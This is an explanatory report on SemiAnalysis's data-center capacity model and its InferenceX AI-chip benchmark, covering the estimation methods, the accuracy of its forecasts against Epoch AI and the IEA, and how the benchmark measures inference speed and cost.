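# SemiAnalysis's AI Datacenter Model and the InferenceMAX (now InferenceX) hardware benchmark

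## SemiAnalysis and the two things it measures

SemiAnalysis is a research firm that covers the semiconductor industry and the chips, data centers and electricity that AI depends on. Its AI Datacenter Model, also sold as the Datacenter Industry Model, is a paid dataset that estimates and forecasts the power capacity of individual data centers around the world. InferenceX is its free benchmark of how fast and how cheaply AI chips run language models. SemiAnalysis launched the benchmark in October 2025 as InferenceMAX and had renamed it by February 2026.

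### The firm and its customers

Dylan Patel ran SemiAnalysis alone in 2020. The firm's biography page, *Dylan Patel*, says he is now chief executive and chief analyst of a full team. Most outsiders know the firm through its newsletter, which SemiAnalysis says has over 333,000 subscribers. Longport's *Both Analyst and Investor* says the business grew from $20 million to about $100 million a year.

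Besides its newsletter, the firm sells consulting and "industry models", which are large datasets with forecasts. The models cover data centers, chip shipments, the cost of running an AI cloud, and energy. Only institutions can buy them, and a newsletter subscription does not include them. According to SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* page, a buyer of the data-center model gets an Excel workbook with dashboard access, a year of quarterly updates, and calls with the analysts. The firm does not publish the price, so buyers have to get a quote from its sales team.

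SemiAnalysis describes three kinds of buyer. Hyperscalers, the very large cloud and internet companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, use the model to compare their rivals' construction with their own. Makers of chips, power equipment and cooling use it to work out where their products will be needed and which sites are running late. Investors use it to decide which companies to back.

The dataset also covers some of these buyers. It includes the sites of Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle, and SemiAnalysis counts hyperscalers and major semiconductor companies among its clients. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) write in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that all of the world's largest technology companies trust the model for investment decisions. A hyperscaler that subscribes therefore pays for estimates of its own sites as well as its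 competitors' sites.

The benchmark has a similar overlap, since AMD and Nvidia, whose chips it compares, supplied much of the hardware for the first version, and their engineers helped tune and debug it. Long Yue, reporting in Chinese on a podcast interview with Patel, wrote that donors including Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle, OpenAI and CoreWeave had given InferenceX more than $50 million worth of hardware. The benchmark now includes Google's and OpenAI's own chips.

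Patel also invests. In a 2026 profile, *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley*, The Information called him a hybrid of media, technology and investing. According to the profile, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised Patel and InferenceX on stage at the company's developer conference, and several days later Patel published a pessimistic note about Nvidia's upcoming Rubin chips.

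### The products side by side

The data-center model is the older of the two. *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, by Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (March 2024), used a database of more than 3,500 data centers in North America and regional totals from another firm, Structure Research, for the other continents. The count on the product page has since risen to 4,000, then 5,000, and now more than 6,000 facilities across several continents, with figures from 2017 through a forecast for 2032.

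InferenceX began with seven chips from Nvidia and AMD. Its tests ran every night until there were too many combinations of chip, software and language model, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* page. Tests now rerun when something in a combination changes, such as a software release or a driver.

| | AI Datacenter Model | InferenceX |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Power capacity of individual data centers, present and forecast | Speed, cost and energy use of AI chips running language models |
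| Main units | Megawatts | Tokens per second (per user, per chip, per megawatt); dollars per million tokens |
| Price | On request; institutions only | Free |
| Openness | Proprietary | Code, data and dashboard open source |
| Updates | Quarterly | Whenever a tested configuration changes |
| Start | In use by March 2024 | October 2025 |

Anyone with the right hardware can check an InferenceX result by rerunning the published script, but non-subscribers can see only the parts of the data-center model that SemiAnalysis chooses to publish. In *Datacenters 2027* (2026), Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel forecast that the world would add more than 50 gigawatts of data-center capacity in 2027. They supported the forecast with a chart of construction starts and wrote that two hyperscalers were driving the rise, but referred readers to the paid product for the companies' names.

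### What a megawatt means

The industry sizes data centers by electrical power rather than floor area, because floor space costs far less than the electrical and cooling equipment that serves it. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts the average load of an American home at about 1.2 kilowatts, so one megawatt would supply roughly 800 homes. But the same data center can have more than one megawatt figure, and these figures differ widely.

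Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros calculate the power needs of a cluster of 20,480 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of the time. Each chip is rated at 700 watts. Adding its share of the rest of the server (processors, memory, networking) brings the total to 1,275 watts, and adding its share of the cluster's storage and switches brings it to 1,389. The whole cluster therefore needs 28.4 megawatts of *critical IT power*, the electrical capacity that has to be available to the computing equipment.

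Cooling and losses in the wiring add to the power the site needs. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power entering the building divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. The example assumes a PUE of 1.25, so with every machine at full load the site would need about 35.5 megawatts from its supplier, which is called the *utility power*. In an older building with a PUE of 1.5, the same chips would need nearly 43 megawatts.

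Average consumption is a different quantity, since machines seldom run at full load. At the 80% utilization that Patel and colleagues assume, the cluster draws an average of about 28.4 megawatts from the grid over a year. This equals the critical IT figure only because two of the assumptions happen to cancel out (0.8 times 1.25 is 1). Patel and colleagues also assume the watts per chip. Seven months later, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues gave about 25.9 megawatts for a cluster of almost the same size, roughly a tenth less per chip.

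The company that runs those 20,480 chips may build a data center for its own use (*self-built* capacity) or rent space from a specialist landlord at a monthly price per kilowatt (*leased* capacity). In intermediate arrangements, the landlord may build to the tenant's specification, or provide a shell with a grid connection and leave the tenant to install the rest.

Large companies lease and build data centers at the same time. SemiAnalysis estimates that Microsoft took more than 60% of new ready-to-use leased capacity from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, while it was also buying tens of thousands of acres to build on. Industry totals based on company statements can double-count capacity, because the landlord and the tenant can each report the same 28.4 megawatts.

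A datacenter's *announced* capacity, which is what the developer says it will build, can differ from its *energized* capacity, which has live electricity. For example, a developer named DataOne is building a 300-megawatt campus in New Jersey for Nebius, one of the newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips (often called neoclouds). In March 2025, the target was 100 megawatts by the end of that year. In mid-December, Knuhtsen and colleagues put the energized capacity at roughly 25 megawatts, judging by the cooling units visible on the roof in satellite images. They added that construction was still very fast by industry standards.

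In February 2026 Axios, in *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, reported a finding by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to 11 gigawatts of the announced capacity due that year showed no sign of construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues think Sightline's count of what is being built misses most ordinary projects, but they agree that many announcements come from developers without financing, equipment on order or a grid connection.

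### How a chip serves a language model

The amount of work a megawatt of computing equipment can do varies widely with the chips, the software and how the operator runs them. InferenceX measures that work for *inference*, which means running a trained model to produce output. It counts the output in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one.

Inference has two phases (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026, *InferenceX v2*). In the first, *prefill*, the chip can process all the tokens in the user's prompt in parallel, so this phase is heavy on arithmetic. The chip stores the intermediate results in the KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

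The second phase is *decode*, in which the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to load the conversation's whole KV cache from memory but does only one token's worth of computation with it, so it spends more time waiting for memory than calculating. Prefill accounts for much of the pause before an answer starts, known as the *time to first token*. Decode determines how fast the answer then arrives, and this speed, measured in tokens per second for one user, is the *interactivity*.

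Decoding for one user at a time wastes most of an expensive chip's capacity. At each step the chip also has to fetch the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which are the same for every user. If fifty people are waiting, the chip can fetch the weights once per step and use them to generate the next token of all fifty answers. This sharply raises the chip's *throughput*, the total number of tokens it produces per second. But each step now involves fifty KV caches and fifty times the arithmetic, so it takes longer, and each user sees slower text.

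In *InferenceMAX™*, the article that launched the benchmark, Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) compare this to a city bus and a Ferrari. The two may cost about the same to own, but the bus spreads that cost over dozens of passengers. The Ferrari leaves at once and drives straight to the destination, but costs far more per passenger.

As a made-up example of the effect on prices, suppose a chip costs $3 an hour regardless of how it is used. With 50 users at 40 tokens per second each, it produces 2,000 tokens a second, or 7.2 million an hour, so a million tokens cost about 42 cents. With 5 users at 120 tokens per second each, every user gets text three times as fast, but the chip produces only 600 tokens a second, so a million tokens cost about $1.39, more than three times as much.

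A chip's speed depends on its load, and a vendor who quotes only the maximum throughput is describing a setting that many customers would find too slow. InferenceX runs each chip under many levels of load and plots throughput against interactivity. The best results form a curve called the *Pareto frontier*, which consists of the settings at which an operator cannot increase either one without reducing the other.

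The relevant part of the curve depends on the use. A voice assistant has to keep up with a conversation, while a simple question-and-answer chatbot can respond more slowly. Patel and colleagues found that a typical company selling access to DeepSeek R1, an openly available Chinese model, delivered around 35 tokens per second to each user. Tom's Hardware pointed out in *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* that the best chip for a given job may not be the fastest one, since buyers pay by the hour and care about how much each hour yields.

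### From megawatts to tokens

The data-center model estimates how many megawatts exist or will exist, and InferenceX measures, among other things, how many tokens per second a megawatt yields. Multiplying the two numbers gives an estimate of how much text a company, or the whole industry, could produce. Similarly, dividing a budget by the cost per million tokens gives how many million tokens it will buy.

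The multiplication works only if both figures use the same kind of megawatt. Otherwise, in a building like the one in the H100 example, the cooling load alone will throw the answer off by a quarter. The capacity also has to be energized and serving users. A cluster that is training a new model produces no answers for users, so the data-center model divides OpenAI's and Anthropic's megawatts between training and inference, building by building. The yield depends on which chips are inside and the interactivity at which the operator runs them.

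SemiAnalysis sells a version of this calculation as the Tokenomics Model, another of its institutional products. It says the model traces the chips now installed to the tokens they produce, and those tokens back to demand for more chips.

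## How the Datacenter Model estimates and forecasts capacity

SemiAnalysis estimates total capacity by adding up individual buildings. It keeps a timeline for each building with five stages, from land purchase to running computers, and reads different records at each stage. Only subscribers can see most of these timelines, but the firm has published much of what it saw at Colossus 2, a data center that xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and is now part of SpaceX.

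### One site through the five stages

At the *land and permits* stage, analysts search county records for land sales, rezoning and permit applications, which often appear before any announcement. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) dates the start of the project to March 7, 2025, when xAI acquired a million-square-foot warehouse and two adjacent sites totaling 100 acres.

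At the *ground broken* stage, software compares frequent satellite images and flags new grading, foundations and steel. Knuhtsen and colleagues say SemiAnalysis trained its image model on hundreds of thousands of satellite images and orders extra images of specific sites on specific days. Colossus 2 largely skipped this stage because the warehouse was already standing.

During *shell and fit-out*, the building gets its roof, backup generators and cooling. The cooling is especially useful for estimating capacity because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site can run only as many chips as it can cool. By August 22, 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had counted 119 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2. They estimated the chillers' total capacity at about 200 megawatts, enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips.

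A site is *energized* once it has live power. Evidence of this includes substations, utility filings, the queue for grid connections, and power data that SemiAnalysis obtains through public-records requests. Images of Colossus 2 showed no substation or turbines on the site, but the analysts found its power plant across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, where seven 35-megawatt gas turbines were running.

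Counts like this are approximate. In mid-May 2026, Cleanview estimated that Southaven had 59 turbines with 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. For July, *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) gave 69 turbines and "more than 1.2 gigawatts", which is ten more turbines for about the same capacity.

The last stage is *live IT load*, when the chips are in place and working. Satellite images don't show the chips, so SemiAnalysis compares the site with its estimates of chip shipments. SpaceX's stock-market filing later provided a better check for Colossus 2. *Colossus 2* (2026), part of a free dataset from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, quotes the filing's figures of about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 megawatts for the first cluster. SemiAnalysis had inferred the same number of chips from the chillers.

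### From megawatts to chips

The firm has published its arithmetic for converting power into chip counts. In 2024 Patel and colleagues expected CoreWeave's building in Plano, Texas, to have up to 50 megawatts of critical IT power. They used a figure of 1,389 watts per H100, including servers and switches, so 50 megawatts would supply about 36,000 chips. They gave a range of 30,000 to 40,000.

If the 50 megawatts were utility power, the analyst would first divide by the PUE. A PUE of 1.25 would leave 40 megawatts for the computers, enough for 28,800 chips. The count also depends on the type of chip. Based on the Colossus 2 figures, each GB200 needs about 1,800 watts, so the Plano building would hold only about 27,500 of them even if all 50 megawatts went to the computers.

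SemiAnalysis does not publish how it gets from a picture of cooling equipment to a number of megawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe the kinds of evidence and then add that the "full stack is not disclosed publicly". Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out one way of doing it:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the ratio of the two capacities. Epoch assumes it is 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence. To estimate the capacity of one cooling unit, Epoch fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, using features such as the number and diameter of the fans.

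Epoch saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each at a Google building in Omaha, and its model estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

No such check is available for most sites. Based on the product specifications, the true capacity could be half or twice the estimate. Where Epoch had a reference value, its estimate was between 77% and 118% of that value, but Epoch had also used those values to tune the model. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The method does not work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious outside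 fans.

### From sites to a forecast

SemiAnalysis totals the buildings' capacity by site, cluster, company and region. It records whether a company built the capacity, leases it or rents it as a cloud service, and who the end user is. At OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, for example, the developer Crusoe builds the data centers, Oracle leases them and OpenAI buys the computing power. Recording these roles separately lets a dataset count the campus's megawatts only once in the total for Texas.

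For the next six quarters, the forecast is based mainly on construction that has already begun. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026), a summary of an interview with Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros, says the method is to find the date when construction started and add the time that operator usually takes to build. That time depends heavily on the building's design. Meta's older H-shaped buildings took two to two and a half years, its later rectangular ones took 12 to 15 months, and it is aiming for six months with large tents. If Meta broke ground in January 2026, a tent would be due in July 2026 and an H-shaped building in 2028.

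Forecasts for later years depend more on projects that are still only planned. Knuhtsen and colleagues treat a project as high-risk until it has at least two of three things: secured land, a defined power supply and approved permits. They place most early-stage projects in 2028 or later and leave out the least likely ones. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of requests from large users, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. SemiAnalysis dismisses 311 gigawatts of that as "phantom" data centers. The forecast runs to 2032, but the firm has not published how it weights projects in the final years.

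SemiAnalysis separately estimates power demand by multiplying its forecasts of chip shipments to more than 50 companies by the power each chip needs. In 2024, Patel and colleagues calculated that three million Nvidia chips would need over 4,200 megawatts, nearly a tenth of the world's data-center capacity at the time. Comparing the chips' power demand with forecast data-center capacity shows which companies and regions will run short of power, and which will have power but too few chips. The shipment figures come from another SemiAnalysis model, so the comparison can expose inconsistencies but can't independently confirm the forecasts.

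The dataset's global coverage is hard to judge because SemiAnalysis does not estimate what share of world capacity it captures. The firm advertised 4,000 facilities in November 2025 and 6,000 in November 2026, but the 2025 page also described a database of just over 3,000. SemiAnalysis said it followed more than 100 neoclouds "site by site" in August 2026, but gave the number as more than 20 that November.

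### The 2024 world forecast

In March 2024 Patel and colleagues forecast that the critical IT power needed by the world's data centers would grow from 49 gigawatts in 2023 to 96 by 2026, with AI accounting for about 40 of the 96. They were partly disputing an International Energy Agency (IEA) projection that AI data centers would use 90 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026. They converted that to about 10 gigawatts and called it too low.

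They were much closer than the IEA on AI. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's dataset have a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, and Epoch estimates that they hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. Scaling up from that share gives about 33 gigawatts worldwide. This estimate is rough because Epoch's range for the share is 30% to 79%, which gives a range of 19 to 50 gigawatts.

The evidence on the total is mixed. Galileo Research's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026) cites an estimate of 103 gigawatts from the property firm JLL, which is close to the forecast, but the figure is second-hand and JLL may define capacity differently. Electricity use suggests a lower total. Scientific American's *Data Centers Will Use Twice as Much Energy by 2030* reports that data centers consumed 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, and IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports a 17% rise the next year, to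 about 485 terawatt-hours. At Patel and colleagues' conversion rate, that corresponds to 54 gigawatts, whereas steady growth from 49 gigawatts to the forecast 96 would have reached 77 by 2025. Idle capacity may explain part of the gap, because new buildings take time to fill and ordinary servers run further below their limits than AI chips do. Still, anyone who used the 2024 forecast to predict electricity demand would have substantially overestimated it.

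The same article forecast that data centers would use 4.5% of world electricity generation by 2030. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projects that they will use 945 terawatt-hours that year, just under 3% of consumption, and the agency's 2026 report still projects that use will double by 2030. Reaching 4.5% would take roughly 1,400 terawatt-hours. The IEA's figure is also a forecast, and its earlier forecast for AI was far too low, but so far demand is not on course to reach SemiAnalysis's number.

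### Calls on individual companies

The firm's clearest success was its September 2025 prediction that growth at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would exceed 20% by the end of the year. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025) made the prediction in *Amazon’s AI Resurgence*, when investors saw Amazon as falling behind in AI. They had seen three campuses with over 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for the AI company Anthropic in the final stages of construction. Amazon (2026) reported 24% growth for the fourth quarter of 2025, and Digital Commerce 360 put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 39.3%. Amazon's sales figures don't show how much of the growth came from those campuses.

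The forecast for xAI did less well. In the same month, SemiAnalysis expected xAI's data-center capacity for a single training cluster to pass Meta's and Anthropic's by the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's largest site, an Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had computing power equal to 300,000 H100s in June 2025. xAI's Colossus 2 had reached only 278,000 by October. But the forecast was for buildings ready to receive chips, which come before working chips, so this comparison doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

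The article's title also called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt data center. In late 2026 Epoch estimated New Carlisle's IT power at 1,037 megawatts and Colossus 2's at 946. Colossus 2 now leads in computing power, so SemiAnalysis was right about the direction but early on the timing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* was early too. It projected that the site would pass a gigawatt of total facility power in February 2026, but in April the site had only 490 megawatts of IT power.

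SemiAnalysis also says that its data revealed Oracle's deals with OpenAI many months before they were announced, but outsiders can't check what clients saw. On June 30, 2025, *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) publicly predicted new gigawatt-scale deals with OpenAI. Three days later, *Oracle Will Build US Data Centres Supplying 4.5GW Compute* (Jackson, 2025) relayed a Bloomberg report of such a deal, which the companies confirmed on July 22. But Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, had forecast more than $130 billion of new contracts two weeks before SemiAnalysis's article. The firm has a stronger claim to have identified the Abilene campus early. According to its *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified*, it had described the site publicly four months before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, their data-center venture, in January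 2025.

Several other claimed successes are about delays. Core Scientific, a landlord to CoreWeave, had promised 250 megawatts by the end of 2025. A satellite image from October 29 showed several buildings at its campus in Denton, Texas, without chillers, and SemiAnalysis says it warned clients before CoreWeave's next earnings report. Knuhtsen and colleagues gave this example in June 2026, and all the examples they chose were successes. They also say their forecast for hyperscalers' own North American buildings at the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. That stability doesn't show that the forecast is accurate, which can only be checked against the capacity that exists at the end of the year.

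One of SemiAnalysis's forecasts can be checked publicly. In June 2026, Oracle told investors that its New Mexico campus would begin delivery in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis forecasts 2029. It had read the filings for the gas pipeline the campus needs and found that the state had refused a right-of-way and federal regulators had opened a full review.

The boldest forecast, still untested, is the August 2026 prediction by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues that SpaceX would go from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to about 10 a year later. For comparison, Bavto (2026) counts 9.9 gigawatts in operation in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market. The prediction follows Musk's target, which The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* reports as closer to ten gigawatts than five. SemiAnalysis supports the prediction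 by pointing to how fast SpaceX builds. It expected one new building to reach 450 to 500 megawatts about five months after the walls started going up. But it concedes that SpaceX still has to search the country for land with easy permits and access to gas. The rule that Knuhtsen and colleagues had set out two months earlier places projects without land or permits in 2028 or later.

### Who cites it, and who can check it

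The model appeals to investors because construction comes before revenue. In the interview that TBPN Digest summarized, Eliahou Ontiveros put the lag for Amazon at about four quarters. Non-clients mostly cite what SemiAnalysis releases for free. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* discusses a ranking of the largest campuses that SemiAnalysis drew from the model for a free video. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* repeats SemiAnalysis's doubts about Stargate. Epoch AI, whose data AI forecasters use, cites a public SemiAnalysis article to support its PUE assumptions.

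Policy researchers have a harder time using the model. The Federation of American Scientists report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells the model to companies and does not make it public. The report's author had worked on Epoch's dataset and used it in the report, so she was not a neutral judge between the two, but she is plainly correct about access. A government that wanted to verify an agreement on AI would need evidence that other parties could examine. The report also cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who object that satellite images can't easily reveal the number or type of chips, or how much power they are using. Their objection applies to both trackers.

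Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's estimates are fairly close for the sites both have described publicly. On September 8, 2025, Epoch counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2, two more than SemiAnalysis had seen in August, and both estimated 200 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the older Colossus 1 at 340 megawatts of IT power, while SemiAnalysis puts it at about 300.

| Site | SemiAnalysis | Epoch AI |
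|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, late summer 2025 | About 200 MW of cooling | 200 MW |
| Colossus 1 | About 300 MW | 340 MW |
| Abilene | About 880 MW under contract (June 2025) | 824 MW in operation (late 2026) |

Agreement on the number of chillers mostly shows that both counts are right. The SpaceX filing is stronger evidence because it came from the owner, but Epoch's later figures for Colossus 2 also rely on it. Epoch interprets the filing's figure of about 830 megawatts by June 2026 as the power of the servers alone, and adds 14% for other computing equipment to get 946 megawatts. Its own analysis of the cooling equipment supports only about 850 megawatts.

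SemiAnalysis and Epoch can also disagree because they define a site differently. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis ranked New Carlisle fourth in the world, while Epoch listed it as the first site to reach a gigawatt. SemiAnalysis had treated groups of linked Google campuses around Omaha and Columbus as single sites. Epoch generally groups only buildings less than 10 kilometers apart.

Epoch publishes the reasoning behind its estimates. For Abilene, it lists six sources that put each building's total power between 139 and 190 megawatts, and it explains why it chose 147. But it covers only 96 sites, mostly in the United States, and few that opened before 2024. It says it misses many data centers under 100 megawatts, and it seldom forecasts more than three years ahead. For smaller sites and those that do little AI work, the free alternatives are directories such as Data Center Map, which vary in completeness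 and accuracy, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

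## How InferenceX measures a chip's speed

InferenceX tests a chip together with a language model and the software that runs the model on it. Software changes alone almost doubled the throughput of AMD's chips on one version of DeepSeek R1 between December 2025 and January 2026.

### One run, from recipe to result

Each test starts with a recipe, a script in the benchmark's public code repository. The recipe specifies the chip, the model, the number format, the serving software and how the chips divide the work.

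The number format sets how many bits the chip uses for each of the model's weights. FP4 uses four bits and FP8 uses eight, so the chip fetches half as much data with FP4, but the coarser rounding can make the answers worse. The serving software, such as the open-source programs vLLM and SGLang or Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, schedules users' requests and runs the model.

Chips can divide the work in several ways. In *tensor parallelism*, each chip holds a slice of every weight matrix, and all the chips work on each token together. This generates each token quickly, but the chips have to combine their results at every layer. In *data parallelism*, each chip or group of chips has its own copy of the model and serves its own users. The groups exchange little data, but each one has to load all the weights.

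GitHub Actions, a service that programmers normally use to test new code automatically, sends the recipe to a server with the right chips. The server loads the model and waits for requests. A client program simulates the users. In the original tests, it keeps a fixed number of requests in progress, such as 64, by sending a new one whenever one finishes.

Chen and colleagues made the runs long enough that slow start-up would barely affect the averages. They initially had no rule on warm-ups, and AMD noticed late in development that Nvidia's DeepSeek setup included a warm-up. SemiAnalysis, AMD and Nvidia agreed to ban warm-ups and to make the DeepSeek tests up to five times longer.

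Anyone can read the log during the run. Afterwards, the timings, token counts and power readings appear on the run's public page, and each point on the dashboard links to the run that produced it. SemiAnalysis says GitHub keeps these files for 90 days, while the results stay in the benchmark's database. After the files expire, a reader can still rerun the recipe but can't inspect the original log.

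Until about January 2026, AMD's runs often used special versions of the serving software that were not in the official releases. Patel and colleagues warn against comparing those runs directly with later ones.

### From single runs to a curve

One run gives one combination of throughput and interactivity. To get a curve, SemiAnalysis repeats the test with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or more requests in flight, and with the work divided among the chips in different ways. Here are five invented results for one type of chip:

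| Setup | Chips sharing the model | Requests in flight | Interactivity (tokens/s per user) | Throughput (tokens/s per chip) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 256 | 30 | 960 |
| B | 4 | 64 | 45 | 720 |
| C | 4 | 16 | 65 | 260 |
| D | 8 | 64 | 70 | 560 |
| E | 8 | 8 | 120 | 120 |

If we ignore the wait for the first token, throughput here is the number of requests times the interactivity, divided by the number of chips. For Setup A, that is 256 × 30 ÷ 8 = 960.

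Setup C is worse than D on both measures, so no operator would choose it. No setup beats A, B, D or E on both measures, so the Pareto frontier is the line through those four. An operator who needs at least 60 tokens per second for each user would choose D, even though A produces far more text per chip.

Two chips rarely have measured points at the same interactivity, so Patel and colleagues compared costs at 35 tokens per second by interpolating between the nearest points on each curve.

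### The original workloads

The first version of the benchmark used three combinations of prompt and answer length:

| Input tokens | Output tokens | Intended to represent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,024 | Chat |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | Reasoning, where the model writes at length before answering |
| 8,192 | 1,024 | Summarizing a document |

The client varied each prompt's length at random between 80% and 100% of the stated figure. Chen and colleagues used random tokens as prompts to avoid *prefix caching*, in which a server reuses the KV cache from an earlier request that begins with the same text instead of processing that text again. How often this happens varies widely between applications, and the team had not yet surveyed real traffic to find a fair rate. Random prompts almost never share a beginning, so SemiAnalysis turned prefix caching off.

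This made the tests simple and repeatable, but they understated performance for any service whose users send the same text repeatedly. Patel and colleagues describe the resulting speeds and costs as a baseline that a real service should at least match.

Random text could also distort *speculative decoding*, in which a small model or an added part of the main model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass. The speedup depends on how many guesses are right. Patel and colleagues found that the share of correct guesses in the 1,024/1,024 test was very similar to the share on MTBench, a set of ordinary chat questions. They did not report the same check for long coding sessions.

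By May 2026, *AGENT.md*, a guidance file in InferenceX's repository, listed only the chat and summarizing lengths as supported. NVIDIA says the fixed-length tests are now in "maintenance mode".

### The February 2026 version

The nightly runs of the first version were hard to manage. Three models, seven chips, three length combinations, two number formats, four load levels and four ways of dividing the work would make 2,016 jobs. Some combinations were impossible, but about 1,500 jobs remained, and GitHub's page for the run timed out while loading them all. Starting more than 500 sets of software a night on Nvidia's Blackwell chips also exposed a slow leak that eventually crashed the chips' driver.

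Most of these reruns were also unnecessary. A test now starts when a developer records a change to its recipe or software in a changelog, so two chips on the same chart may have results from different weeks. One comparison in the February article used AMD results from February 12 and Nvidia results from January 23, with different versions of SGLang.

The February version also tested more of the techniques that large AI services use. One is *disaggregated prefill*, which runs prefill (reading the prompt) and decode (writing the answer) on separate groups of chips so that new prompts don't interrupt answers already in progress. The first version had tested this only on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 closely linked chips. The new version added five more Nvidia systems and AMD's MI355X.

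Separating the phases lets an operator choose how many chips each one gets. For long prompts and maximum throughput, the best recipes used up to four groups of prefill chips for each decode group. For fast answers to a few users, they used one prefill group for three or four decode groups. Separation also delays the start of the answer, because the prompt's KV cache, which can be hundreds of megabytes, first has to cross the network.

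Another technique, *wide expert parallelism*, spreads a model over many more chips. DeepSeek R1 has 256 "experts" in each of its main layers, and each token uses only eight of them. Each chip holds 32 experts per layer if eight chips share the model, but only four if 64 chips do. This leaves more memory for users' KV caches, and each expert's weights, once loaded, serve eight times as many tokens. But the chips must constantly send tokens to one another, so the method works best with very fast links.

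According to the introduction to the February article, the benchmark covers both techniques for every recent AMD chip. But the results include no disaggregated runs for the MI300X or MI325X, and no MI355X run spreads the experts over more than eight chips.

### Checking the answers

A server can generate tokens quickly because a bad setting is cutting prompts short or corrupting the calculations. To catch such errors, SemiAnalysis added an accuracy check in February 2026. The check runs the model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

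Patel and colleagues admitted that GSM8K is "very easy", so scores may hardly change when the model's arithmetic becomes slightly less accurate. Developers also often tune low-precision models on GSM8K. The team planned to add harder tests, including graduate-level science questions and real programming tasks. In October 2025, Chen and colleagues had already promised two harder tests.

GSM8K still appears to be the main check. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) says that every point now has an accuracy check, but it cites only GSM8K scores when it discusses model accuracy. GSM8K does catch severe faults. One AMD setup's score fell to zero when it failed to pass the KV cache from its prefill chips to its decode chips.

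But GSM8K problems are a few sentences long, so they can't reveal faults that appear only with very long prompts. One version of SGLang had a bug that put parts of the KV cache in the wrong place, which a speed test alone would have missed. On a test with 127,500 tokens of shared text, the model found 2 of 128 hidden facts before the fix and all 128 after it.

### Why coding agents need a different test

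A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code works in a loop. The model processes the task, generates a request to read a file or run a command, and uses the result to generate the next step. Each time, the program sends the model the whole conversation so far plus a little new text. After dozens of turns the prompt is very long, but the server has already processed nearly all of it.

SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* illustrates this with a typical session. At the twentieth request, the server takes 234,900 tokens from its KV cache, processes 1,600 new ones and generates 390. In a test with caching switched off, the chip would process all 236,500 input tokens, about 148 times as many as in real use.

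The server's main difficulty is storing all those caches and finding the right one. If a chip's fast memory is full, the server can move caches to the computer's ordinary memory (DRAM) or delete them and recompute them later. If several chips keep separate caches, each request has to go to the chip that holds its conversation's cache. In one test of the MiniMax M3 model on Nvidia's GB200, requests kept reaching the wrong chips, so the server reused only 28.8% of the input when it could have reused 96%.

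Tests that use short, unrelated prompts can also miss serious software faults. AMD's serving software, ATOM, found the right cached text but discarded most of it because a small accompanying piece was missing. A fix raised the share it reused on the same recorded sessions from 5.6% to 96.45%. The original tests could not have shown any difference because they ran with prefix caching off.

### Recording and replaying real sessions

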